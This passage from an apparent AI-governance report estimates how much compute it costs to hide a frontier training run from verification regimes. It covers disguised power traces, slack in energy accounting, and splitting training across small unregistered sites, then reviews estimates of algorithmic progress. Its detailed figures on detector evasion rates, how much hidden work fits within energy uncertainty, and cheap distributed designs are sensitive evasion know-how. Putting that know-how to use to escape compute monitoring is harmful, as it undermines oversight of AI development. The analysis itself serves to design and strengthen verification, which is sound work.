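| Probe, detector trained on ordinary work only | 1.6× to 1.7× for full fine-tuning | 8% to 26% of five-second traces |
| Probe, detector also trained on other disguises | 1.5× to 3.3×, plus LoRA's learning penalty | 12% to 52% of five-second traces |
| Probe, with the added rule | None of the four | 0% to 2% of five-second traces |
| Facility meter, five minutes | 1.8× to 1.9× | 73% |
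| Facility meter, one day | 1.8× to 1.9× | 13% |

The facility meter imposes the same 1.9× compute penalty in the last two rows, but it is much more useful in the last row, where it has an 87% chance of catching the run within a day. A government that reported only the penalty would leave out this difference. No tested disguise gives an evader at least an even chance of going undetected for a day, so the penalty for an evader who needs those odds has not been measured.

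It may still be possible to hide training, because researchers have tested only a handful of disguises and an untested one may lose less compute. One possibility, which Kimpson and colleagues did not model, is energy storage that evens out the building's power draw. Data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid. It would cost money but would not reduce throughput, so a compute multiplier would not include that cost. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could respond by metering power between the storage and the chips.

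An estimate of the compute lost to hiding training must also include the detector's false-alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues built three further classifiers and tested them on five loads that were not training but had a similar rhythm, such as inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Each classifier flagged at least 97% of the traces from each load. A verifier who can't investigate so many alarms might raise the threshold, and then disguises that lose less compute would succeed.

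In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) pitted a detector that used the chip's own readings of power, temperature and activity against an evader. Over five rounds, they tried 20 families of disguise on nine GPU models. In the last round, the evader could study the inner workings of the previous detector, and up to 94% of its attempts escaped detection. After retraining on other disguises, the detector caught only 42.6% of the hardest family. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such disguises would be uneconomic at the scale of the largest runs, because they dilute the training or leave chips idle. But they don't report how much throughput each disguise lost, so a compute multiplier can't be calculated from their detection rates.

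### Accounting for the work

Compute accounting aims to leave too little unexplained capacity for a hidden training run, so it doesn't need to recognise training. The hidden share, f, is the fraction of total capacity that an evader can use unnoticed. If accounting verifies 95% of capacity, f is 5%.

An undisguised run in that 5% still has an evasion multiplier of 1, but to finish by the same date as a run that used the whole facility, the evader would need a facility 20 times as large. For a fixed deadline, then, the hidden share acts as a multiplier of

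m = 1/f

which is 20× here. Verifying 99% of capacity would give 100×, and verifying 80% would give 5×.

The formula assumes that the open run would have used every chip in the facility. Developers also need chips for customers and experiments, so one training run may use far fewer. If the open run would have used a quarter of the chips, the evader's 5% is a fifth of that, and the multiplier is 5× instead of 20×. In general, the multiplier is the open run's share of the chips divided by the hidden run's share.

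The same permitted percentage also allows more hidden work in a larger facility. Five percent of 100,000 H100s is 5,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, they could do the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of GPT-4's training in about four months. To prevent a run of a given size, a verifier has to permit a smaller share in a larger facility.

If the verifier also has a power meter, the hidden run may need a disguise as well as a small share of the chips, and the penalties multiply. A disguise with a 1.9× penalty, on a run using 5% of the chips, would give a combined penalty of 38×. This assumes the meter can detect a run that small, since otherwise the run would need no disguise. Kimpson and colleagues tested training runs that drew as little as 20% of the facility's AI power, and the detector caught them all, but they did not test a run at 5%. Other training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest of the power in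 those tests, and a hidden run surrounded by inference might look different.

### How much hidden work a power reading can exclude

Every operation uses energy, so a total energy reading might limit how many operations a chip could have performed. In their other paper, Kimpson and colleagues use measurements on A100 chips to calculate how much extra work could run without making the total look suspicious. They assume the verifier has a trustworthy meter and a declaration of the work done.

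The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data, the chip's voltage and where in memory the data sits. For declared work in a 16-bit format, measurements ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. An operator whose declared work was really at the low end could use the difference for hidden work, and the total would still be consistent with the declared work alone. The power that the chip draws regardless of its workload is also uncertain, with a range of about 41 watts.

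The paper's worst case occurs when declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. The uncertainty in the energy used by declared work is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10), or about 0.46 picojoules per operation of total capacity. Uncertainty in background power adds about 0.13, for a total of 0.59 picojoules. Hidden work uses at least 0.51 picojoules per operation, so this slack could power hidden work equal to 0.59/0.51 = 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity.

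The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which in this case is 58% of the period. An A100's published peak speed is twice as high in an 8-bit format as in the 16-bit format of the declared work, so the free time also allows 8-bit hidden work of up to 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times the declared capacity of the whole machine.

A bound of 1.16 times the machine's capacity does not rule out hiding work that uses the whole machine. Real schedules may not be able to reach this bound, since it sets every uncertain quantity to the value that most helps the evader. Kimpson and colleagues tested pairs of jobs that drew the same total energy, one with extra work hidden in it and one without. The most they hid was 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true limit for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and the corresponding multiplier is at most 2.4× and possibly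 1×.

Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own hardware should help, because the verifier learns how much energy that work actually uses. If the re-run is accurate to 0.05 picojoules per operation, the bound falls to 0.34. About three quarters of the remaining slack comes from the uncertain background power, which re-running does not reduce.

This improvement requires the verifier to know the clock speed at which the operator ran the work, because a chip's energy use depends on its clock speed and voltage. Kimpson and colleagues find that without this information the bound stays at about 1, and re-running the work gains almost nothing beyond checking the number format. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might be able to measure the clock speed, but no method is ready to use.

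The table gives their bounds and the multiplier each would imply for a fixed deadline. The conversion to multipliers is not theirs.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work, at most (share of capacity) | Multiplier, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1× |
| The same, with hidden work in 16-bit format | 0.66 | 1.5× |
| Declared work re-run, clock speed unknown | About 1 | About 1× |
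| Declared work re-run, clock speed known | 0.34 | 2.9× |
| The same, with hidden work in 16-bit format | 0.23 | 4.3× |
| Re-run, clock speed known, hidden work costs as much energy as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 | 14× |
| The same, with a narrower range for background power | 0.059 | 17× |

The 16-bit rows are probably the most relevant to hidden training. Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit pretraining an unlikely route to a powerful model, so an evader would have to use the 16-bit format, which is slower and uses more energy. The last two rows look much stronger, but they come from measurements of two 8-bit versions of a layer from an already-trained language model, and hidden training would use different arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues call these rows a conditional case study and don't claim that all useful work takes that much energy.

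Even with every condition in place, the power reading leaves 5.9% of capacity unexplained, slightly more than the 5% in the accounting example. Filling the machine with genuine declared work helps most. If the verifier confirmed that declared 16-bit work had taken up 95% of the chip's capacity, hidden 16-bit work could use no more than the remaining 5%, whatever the energy readings showed. Confirming the declared work is the hard part, and Kimpson and colleagues assume that another method does it.

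### From one chip to a large cluster

Most of these measurements come from single chips, and none comes from a working data centre. Training is probably easier to recognise at larger scale. When thousands of chips train together, their power rises and falls in step, so this rhythm grows in proportion to the number of chips, while independent fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only with the square root of that number. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm on a single A100 changed its power draw by only about 0.4%, and they regard a single card as the hardest case for detection.

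Rahman and Tajdari's results point the same way. Their detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on machines with up to eight chips, compared with 42.6% for the hardest disguise on one chip. Some of the difference may come from weaker disguises, because the four multi-chip disguises did not include the ones designed by an evader who had studied the detector, which were the hardest to catch. A detector trained on eight GPU models also recognised undisguised training on the ninth at least 99.4% of the time, which suggests that the signs of training are not specific to one GPU model.

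The learning penalty is harder to extrapolate. The 30-million-parameter model is about 10,000 times smaller than the 290-billion-parameter model that a well-planned 10²⁵ FLOP run would train, and its training took more than 100 million times less compute. Kimpson and colleagues compare their measurements with an older formula for how much a model gains from a training step on a batch of size B:

progress = B / (B + B_noise)

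B_noise is the batch size at which a step makes half as much progress as it would with unlimited data. Once a batch is much larger than this, extra data is mostly wasted. The disguise wastes data in this way, so its penalty should be smaller when ordinary batches are small compared with B_noise. For the version with the larger penalty, the formula predicts 184% when the ordinary batch size equals B_noise and 53% when B_noise is 16 times larger. A large run that used small batches relative to B_noise might therefore have a much smaller penalty than the 1.9× or 3.7× from the experiment.

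However, the formula underestimated the penalty for both versions of the experiment. At the B_noise that Kimpson and colleagues measured, it gives 163% for the version with the larger penalty, where the measured penalty was 267%. For the other version it gives only about 25%, a calculation they don't report, and the measured penalty was 93%. The formula therefore can't show that the penalty would shrink at scale. Finding out would require repeating the experiment on larger models, and even a few steps up in size would show whether the multiplier rises or falls.

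Limits on the amount of hidden work probably get looser with scale. Kimpson and colleagues checked three more A100s and found that their energy use agreed to within 2% to 3%, but they give no limit for a cluster. An operator with many chips can choose how to spread the declared work among them, and a building's meter also records cooling and losses in the power supply. Kimpson and colleagues also couldn't control the clock speed in their experiments. An operator who could would have a wider range of energy use in which to hide work, so even the single-chip figures for hidden work may be too low.

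## What it costs to split training across small unregistered sites

An evader can also avoid monitored data centres by spreading a training run across many sites, each too small to require registration. The sites then have to train one model together over slow connections, which wastes compute.

Distance between sites wastes very little compute by itself. Epoch AI planned a hypothetical run on 10 gigawatts of power at 23 large sites, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Exchanging gradients would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run, a multiplier of 1.05, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Each site would draw 300 megawatts or more, so a verifier would be very unlikely to miss it. Most of the penalty comes from keeping sites small and linking them over the ordinary internet.

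Rahman's simulator gives the fullest published estimate of that penalty. It models a well-funded developer who keeps every site within the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and other MIRI researchers proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, a household internet speed, and the run can last up to 740 days. For each target, the simulator finds the cheapest hardware that reaches it. It covers only pretraining, the hardest phase to split across sites.

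### From operations to model quality

Rahman starts with the number of operations the chips perform on training and reduces it twice:

local-equivalent compute = operations × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Local-equivalent compute is the compute a single cluster would need to make the same progress on the same model. Quality-adjusted compute is the compute a single cluster would need to reach the same quality with a model of the best size. The factors η and χ both lie between 0 and 1. The hidden run performs 1/(ηχ) times as many operations as an equally good open run. This ratio is the hidden run's evasion multiplier, provided its chips stay as busy as an open run's.

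Up to four losses make up η, all learning penalties. In most of the runs that Rahman modelled, by far the largest comes from averaging. Each site, or group of sites, trains its own copy of the model on different text, and the software periodically averages the copies. Because the copies may have improved in different ways, their average can be worse than any of them. This loss takes 10% to 85% of the compute across the modelled runs. It grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the size of the model, because copies of a large model tend to develop more similarly.

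The other losses are smaller. Copies that synchronise only occasionally drift apart, which wastes 2% to 10%. Compressing the updates makes them slightly inaccurate, which wastes about 1%. The fourth loss applies only if the model is too big for one site and the evader divides it between several. The sites then have to send each other intermediate results, which are degraded by compression.

The other factor, χ, accounts for models being the wrong size. A site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold, so a large run overtrains a small model, meaning it uses far more text than is efficient for a model of that size. Rahman uses the Chinchilla scaling law to convert the resulting loss into compute.

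### The multiplier at each scale

Rahman publishes η, χ and the hardware cost for seven runs. The multipliers below are calculated from them.

| Local-equivalent compute of the hidden run (FLOP) | Equally good open run (FLOP) | 1/η | 1/χ | Multiplier, 1/(ηχ) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ (target 10²⁴) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3× | $1.6 million |
| 3.4 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7× | $6.3 million |
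| 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 | 1.6 | 4.3× | $30.7 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 | 2.7 | 11× | $91.3 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 | 3.1 | 20× | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | 3.4 | 8.1× | $2.32 billion |
| 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 | 4.7 | 12× | $3.80 billion |

The penalty grows with scale because the size of each site is capped. A bigger run needs more sites and so has more copies to average, and η falls from 0.80 in the smallest run to 0.15 at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B. Each site's memory is also limited, which means much of the extra compute goes into overtraining. The model is trained on 1.3 times the ideal amount of text for its size in the 10²⁴ run, 7 times in the 10²⁵ run, and 51 times in the 10²⁶ run.

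Returns on hardware therefore fall quickly. Moving from the 10²⁵ run to GPT-4's scale triples the cost, but increases the compute an open run would need to match the model by only 22%. Rahman's figure of $31 million for evading the EU AI Act's threshold is the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP of local-equivalent compute. Matching the quality of an open 10²⁵ run would cost between $91 million and $441 million with the designs in the table, though a search that optimized for quality directly might find a cheaper design.

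The multiplier then drops from 20× to 8.1× between the fifth and sixth runs. At this scale the evader switches to dividing each copy of the model between sites, which is now the most efficient method. With the switch, η recovers from 0.15 to 0.42, while χ keeps falling. Rahman gives only the combined η for each run, so it is unclear which component improves.

The drop disappears after accounting for the time chips spend waiting, which the formula 1/(ηχ) leaves out. If the chips worked at 40% of peak speed for 740 days, the hardware in the first five runs would deliver the published compute almost exactly, but the hardware in the last two would deliver 15 times the published figure. Most likely, the chips in those two runs spend most of their time waiting for results from other sites, which cuts throughput by about 93%.

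Multiplying by 15 raises the multiplier from 8.1× to about 120× for the GPT-5 run and from 12× to about 180× for the 10²⁶ run. With this adjustment, the penalty rises at every step in the table. At Rahman's prices, about $21 million of hardware in a single building could train the same model as the $3.8 billion network in the same two years.

The effect of a slower connection supports this reading. When bandwidth drops from 100 to 10 megabits per second, the hardware cost of the cheapest 10²⁵ run rises from $30.7 million to $2.79 billion, yet the multiplier given by the formula falls from the 4.3× in the table to 2.5×. The formula therefore leaves out nearly all of the increase in cost. Rahman nevertheless advises against capping bandwidth, because a cap low enough to matter would disrupt ordinary internet users and a determined evader could get around it.

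### Three multipliers for one run

At least three multipliers are defensible for the 10²⁵ run. η alone gives 2.7×, and including χ gives 4.3×. Rahman compares hardware costs and puts them at about 3× those of a single cluster. The difference between 2.7× and 3× probably reflects chip prices, since the cheapest design for this run uses a $28,000 chip, which costs 12% more than a $25,000 H100, and 2.7 × 1.12 is about 3.

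The first two figures compare the hidden run with an open run of the same undersized model. An open developer with that much compute would train a bigger model, so only 4.3× is a true evasion multiplier. For a model of equal quality, the hidden run's hardware costs nearly 5× as much as an open run's.

Rahman considers χ "excessively pessimistic" when overtraining is modest. Running a model over its lifetime usually takes between a tenth and ten times as much compute as training it. Developers can also get better answers by using more compute each time they run a model, which gives them another reason to overtrain a small model that needs little compute to run. Counting all overtraining as waste therefore exaggerates the penalty.

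This argument is convincing for the two smallest runs, where overtraining is 1.3 to 1.4 times and χ hardly changes the result. It is weaker at 7 times, and weaker still at 21 to 51 times, as in the larger runs. It also applies only to an evader who plans to run the model heavily, for example as thousands of copies. For the 10²⁵ run, 2.7× is a reasonable lower limit, and 4.3× is the better estimate for an evader who mainly wants the most capable model.

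### Counting memory as well as speed

Earlier thresholds for registering clusters counted only computing speed. Rahman points out that chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed, so a site can stay under the speed limit and hold 4,000 GB of memory, over three times the 1,280 GB in 16 H100s. A site with more memory can hold a larger model, which reduces both the averaging loss and the overtraining. He recommends that the agreement also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory on AI chips. In April 2026, MIRI announced that it had made this change.

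The rule should place little burden on ordinary owners. Research workstations with four to eight chips and standard AI servers with 640 GB of memory would stay below its threshold, as would rendering farms, which use a different kind of memory.

The estimates for evaders are less consistent. Rahman calculates that the rule would cut the largest model an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters, require about five times as many sites for the same model quality, and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model by roughly 50%. MIRI also gives five times as many sites but says the cost of "frontier-scale" models nearly doubles.

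Neither publishes the calculation, but the difference is probably due to scale. MIRI gives no FLOP figure for "frontier-scale", and the rule's effect varies widely with scale. In Rahman's results, the cheapest designs at 10²⁴, at GPT-5's scale and at 10²⁶ already comply with the memory limit, so the limit would not raise their cost. It affects only the four runs in between, and a near-doubling could apply to one of the larger ones, such as the run at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B.

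Rahman also revised the simulator's assumption about how well updates compress after another group published better results, and the April figure may come from an earlier version. A rough check supports the lower estimate. Cutting a site from 4,000 GB to 1,280 GB leaves it with 32% of its chips, and five times as many of these smaller sites would cost 1.6 times as much. Until someone publishes the calculation, 1.5× to 2× is a fair range for the added cost. If all the extra money buys more chips of the same kind, the 10²⁵ multiplier would rise from 4.3× to between 6.5× and 8.7×.

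The added cost also depends on the assumed connection speed. At 300 megabits per second, the cheapest design for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs $18.6 million and already falls within the memory limit, so the limit doesn't raise the cost of reaching that FLOP count. It still restricts quality, because the resulting model is only as good as one from an open run of 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of 6.4 × 10²⁴.

This restriction on quality may matter more to an ambitious evader than the extra compute. Under the scaling-law constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with a seventh of the parameters of an open developer's model can never match it, however long it trains. A 91-billion-parameter model therefore could not match an open run above roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To go further, the evader would have to divide the model between sites, which would leave the chips idle most of the time. At the agreement's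 limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, a 91-billion-parameter model is close to the ideal size, so the memory rule does almost nothing to deter the smallest run that the agreement forbids. The penalty at that scale is only 1.3×.

Having to run more sites may deter evaders more than the extra cost does, because every site needs equipment, visits and people who might report it. If each site independently had a 1% chance of discovery during the run, an operation with 30 sites would have a 74% chance of staying completely hidden, and one with 150 sites only a 22% chance. Finding one site might not end the run. MIRI notes that an owner could deny that the site was part of anything larger. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites together, because newer training methods can continue after losing some sites.

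*The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says the memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, governments could lower the size limit for unregistered clusters, but this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. The paper also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though it warns that capable adversaries might get around this. Rahman rates the effectiveness of traffic monitoring as very low against both companies and states.

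### How far the model extrapolates

The components of η come from experiments on models of at most 16 billion parameters, with at most 16 copies training at once. Rahman extrapolates from these to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. He says that the extrapolations usually assume worse performance than the experiments showed, and that the exact values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The loss from splitting a model across sites is the least certain. Under cautious assumptions about compressing the intermediate results, quality-adjusted compute in a network of 2,000 sites falls by 49%, which would roughly double the multiplier.

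The largest real test is Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model that a group of developers trained over the internet with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, and it matched Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, after training on substantially less text. Rahman takes this as confirming the simulator's predictions at that size. The run is good evidence that training at this scale can keep chips busy, but weaker evidence about how much learning is lost, because training methods and data improved between the two models and those gains could hide a loss. A direct test would be to train the same model in one cluster with the same methods.

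Rahman also acknowledges that errors in the scaling law could make the hidden runs look either better or worse than they would be. Such errors don't affect the hardware costs, which depend on local-equivalent compute and not on χ.

Some of the simulator's assumptions favour the evader. It assumes that all sites finish their work at the same time, although Rahman expects known techniques to deal with most delays. It also assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. He estimates that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, more than developers have so far gathered from the open web. His figures for the 10²⁶ run, 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations on a model of 180 billion parameters, imply even more, about 235 trillion tokens. An evader without that much text would have to reuse it, and the model would learn less from each repetition, which would raise the multiplier.

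The costs also depend on the length of the run. A run that takes too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money, so Rahman sets the longest sensible run at

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about 4.5 months. He assumes instead that an international agreement slows hardware progress to 6% a year, algorithmic progress to 50% and spending growth to 3%, which gives 740 days.

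An evader with only 4.5 months would need at least 5.4 times as many chips for the 10²⁵ run, or about $165 million of hardware. The larger network would also have more copies to average, which would raise the multiplier. The two-year figures therefore fit a scenario in which algorithms improve 1.5× a year, and shouldn't be paired with the recent rate of 3×. Rahman finds that six-month runs would still exceed the legal thresholds by wide margins, so a shorter run would make evasion more expensive but not impossible.

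### A second opinion on feasibility

Epoch AI reviewed the same techniques in December 2025 and also concluded that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of the largest models, but it estimated a lower penalty, 1.5× for eight sites. Multiplying by 1.5 again for each further eightfold increase in sites gives about 6× at 10,000 sites, an extrapolation that Epoch calls naive. For the numbers of sites in Rahman's runs, the same rule gives about 2.0× at 10²⁵ FLOP and 3.5× at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, compared with 2.7× and 6.6× from his values for η alone.

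The two estimates are not fully independent, because both rely on the same 2025 experiments by Charles and colleagues for the loss from averaging copies. In both, this loss grows more slowly than the number of sites, but they differ on how much more slowly, and no experiment has used enough sites to resolve the difference. Epoch AI also compared INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, with a conventional model that took a similar amount of compute at about the same time. The two scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index, which suggests a small penalty at 6 × 10²² FLOP. However, a single pair of models is weak evidence, and the conventional one specialised in coding.

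Epoch AI is more sceptical that anyone will do this. The largest internet-trained models had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones. Their compute was growing 20× a year, compared with 5× for the largest conventional runs, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether that growth could continue, Epoch AI looked at two existing networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The machines and buildings behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI hardware would support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised projects were unlikely to match the largest runs this decade.

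That conclusion applies to volunteers and small companies pooling spare chips. It applies much less to a state or a rich company that buys its own, whose obstacles are the price and the risk of discovery. MIRI expects an agreement to locate so many existing chips at the start that evaders would have few left to hide. Epoch AI put the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If inspectors found the 98.5% that Plan A's designers expect, about 235,000 would still be missing. At Rahman's prices, the 10²⁶ run needs about 75,000, so one evader would need roughly a third of all the missing chips. The 10²⁵ run would need less than 1% of them.

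## How fast training algorithms improve

The algorithmic progress rate, g, is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls in a year. If g is 3, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now. Some researchers instead give a halving time of h months, which converts to g = 2^(12/h). A halving time of 12 months gives g = 2, and one of 3 months gives g = 16.

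Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3× to 60× a year, partly because the term has four different meanings. Pretraining efficiency is the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Other studies measure the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), so their estimates also include gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Some estimates instead track the price of running a model of a given quality, which isn't a training cost.

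In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Frontier progress is how much better algorithms improve the best models, for a given growth in compute. It is hard to measure because it depends on runs that never happened, such as a 2012 design trained with today's compute, so researchers have to train small versions of the old design and extrapolate. Measuring catch-up progress takes only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

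Catch-up may well be faster. Once a strong model exists, other developers know the goal is reachable, may learn how the first developer did it, and can train a smaller model on the strong model's outputs (distillation).

### Compute for a fixed loss

The usual figure of 3× a year for algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring quality by perplexity, a rescaled version of loss. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the pretraining compute needed for a fixed quality halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is an improvement of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). The same source gives a halving time of 9 months for image classification (interval 4 to 25 months).

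In an early 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, kept the central estimate of 3× but gave a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64×, calculated from updated data. He also acknowledged that one of his papers had assumed that all labs have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

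The 2024 estimate is also historical. Its data end in 2023, before reasoning models, and it leaves out everything that developers do after pretraining.

### Compute for a fixed benchmark score

Benchmarks measure capability more directly than loss does, but leading models soon score close to 100% on each one, so no single test covers many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale, using 1,324 test scores. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so that a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute:

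capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by the factor

g = e^(Δb / k)

Estimating k requires models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in size. Only three families had enough public data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

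The result depends heavily on k. The first two generations of Llama give 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the 95% intervals for the three families together span 1× to 50×. A lower k raises g because the fit attributes less of the past improvement to growing compute and more to algorithms, and because each unit of algorithmic improvement is then equivalent to more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

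They also tried three other methods. Estimating k from every model with a compute estimate gives 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×). This is probably too low, because later models had better algorithms as well as more compute, which makes compute look more useful than it is. A regression on compute and release date gives 20× (7× to 40×), but compute grew as algorithms improved, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects. Following the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9× (3× to 40×).

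*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability differently, using time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Based on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the paper estimates that doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

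The horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If each doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, that pace requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Physical compute grew about 4× a year on these figures, which leaves about 3.5× for algorithms. The 95% interval is 1.9× to 37×, and Whitfill and colleagues advise caution because the estimate relies on only two model families.

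The estimate is also sensitive to the seven-month doubling time. METR researchers found that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. With the other numbers unchanged, a four-month doubling time would give about 25× a year, a figure that Whitfill and colleagues don't report. Part of that acceleration probably came from the arrival of reasoning models, which can happen only once.

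### Catching up with an existing model

Scher measured catch-up progress with models from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Intelligence Index, the company Artificial Analysis's average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, he found the models that had reached at least that score with less compute than any earlier model had needed, and fitted a line through them. The slope of the line is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

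The slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. Their mean, weighted by Scher's judgement of how much each score level should count, was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. After considering other studies, Scher settled on 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That is a gain in training efficiency of roughly 40× a year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it produces much longer answers.

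Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that slopes this scattered showed the method was unreliable. He first blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted mean of 44×, down from 57×, and the same median of 16×. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still thought the drop in the mean was large for two data points.

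Shah's other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also move some of the cost from training to running the model. Scher replied that running costs are usually small compared with a malicious actor's budget, citing an experiment in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 per success. Shah thought running costs do matter for economically useful tasks at the edge of what current models can do.

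Scher and Shah disagreed less when they made forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less. Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, or 13 times less, with an 80% interval equivalent to 4 to 63 times less. Shah expected real catch-up progress to be slower than progress on the index, but agreed that 3× was too low.

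### Falling prices

The price of answers of a given quality has also fallen quickly. Scher calculated a median fall of 37× a year in the price per token for a fixed index score. Epoch AI found rates of 9×, 40× and 900× at three levels of capability. These figures overstate the saving to customers, because newer models often use more tokens to answer the same question.

*The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 paper led by Hans Gundlach, counted the tokens as well. It found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell 5× to 10× a year for leading models. The rate was about 3× after restricting the data to open models, to remove the effect of competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the figure at 3.22× for one set of difficult science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×.

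That paper treats the similarity to the pretraining rate as a sign that the two measurements agree, but this is weak evidence because developers can overtrain a small model to make it cheaper to run. The paper cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training cuts the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. Price estimates are therefore a poor guide to an evader's training costs.

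### Why the estimates differ

After reviewing most of these studies, Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including the stages after pretraining, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He added that these estimates might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Rate per year | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3×, later 1.5× to 64× | 8.4 months |
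| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× | 6.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.6 months |
| Scher, median | Index score | 16× | 10× to 100× for most other ways of analysing the data | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | Index score | 57× | As above | 2 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score, counting the cost of running the model | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× | 7.1 months |
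| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Capability, counting all training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 months |

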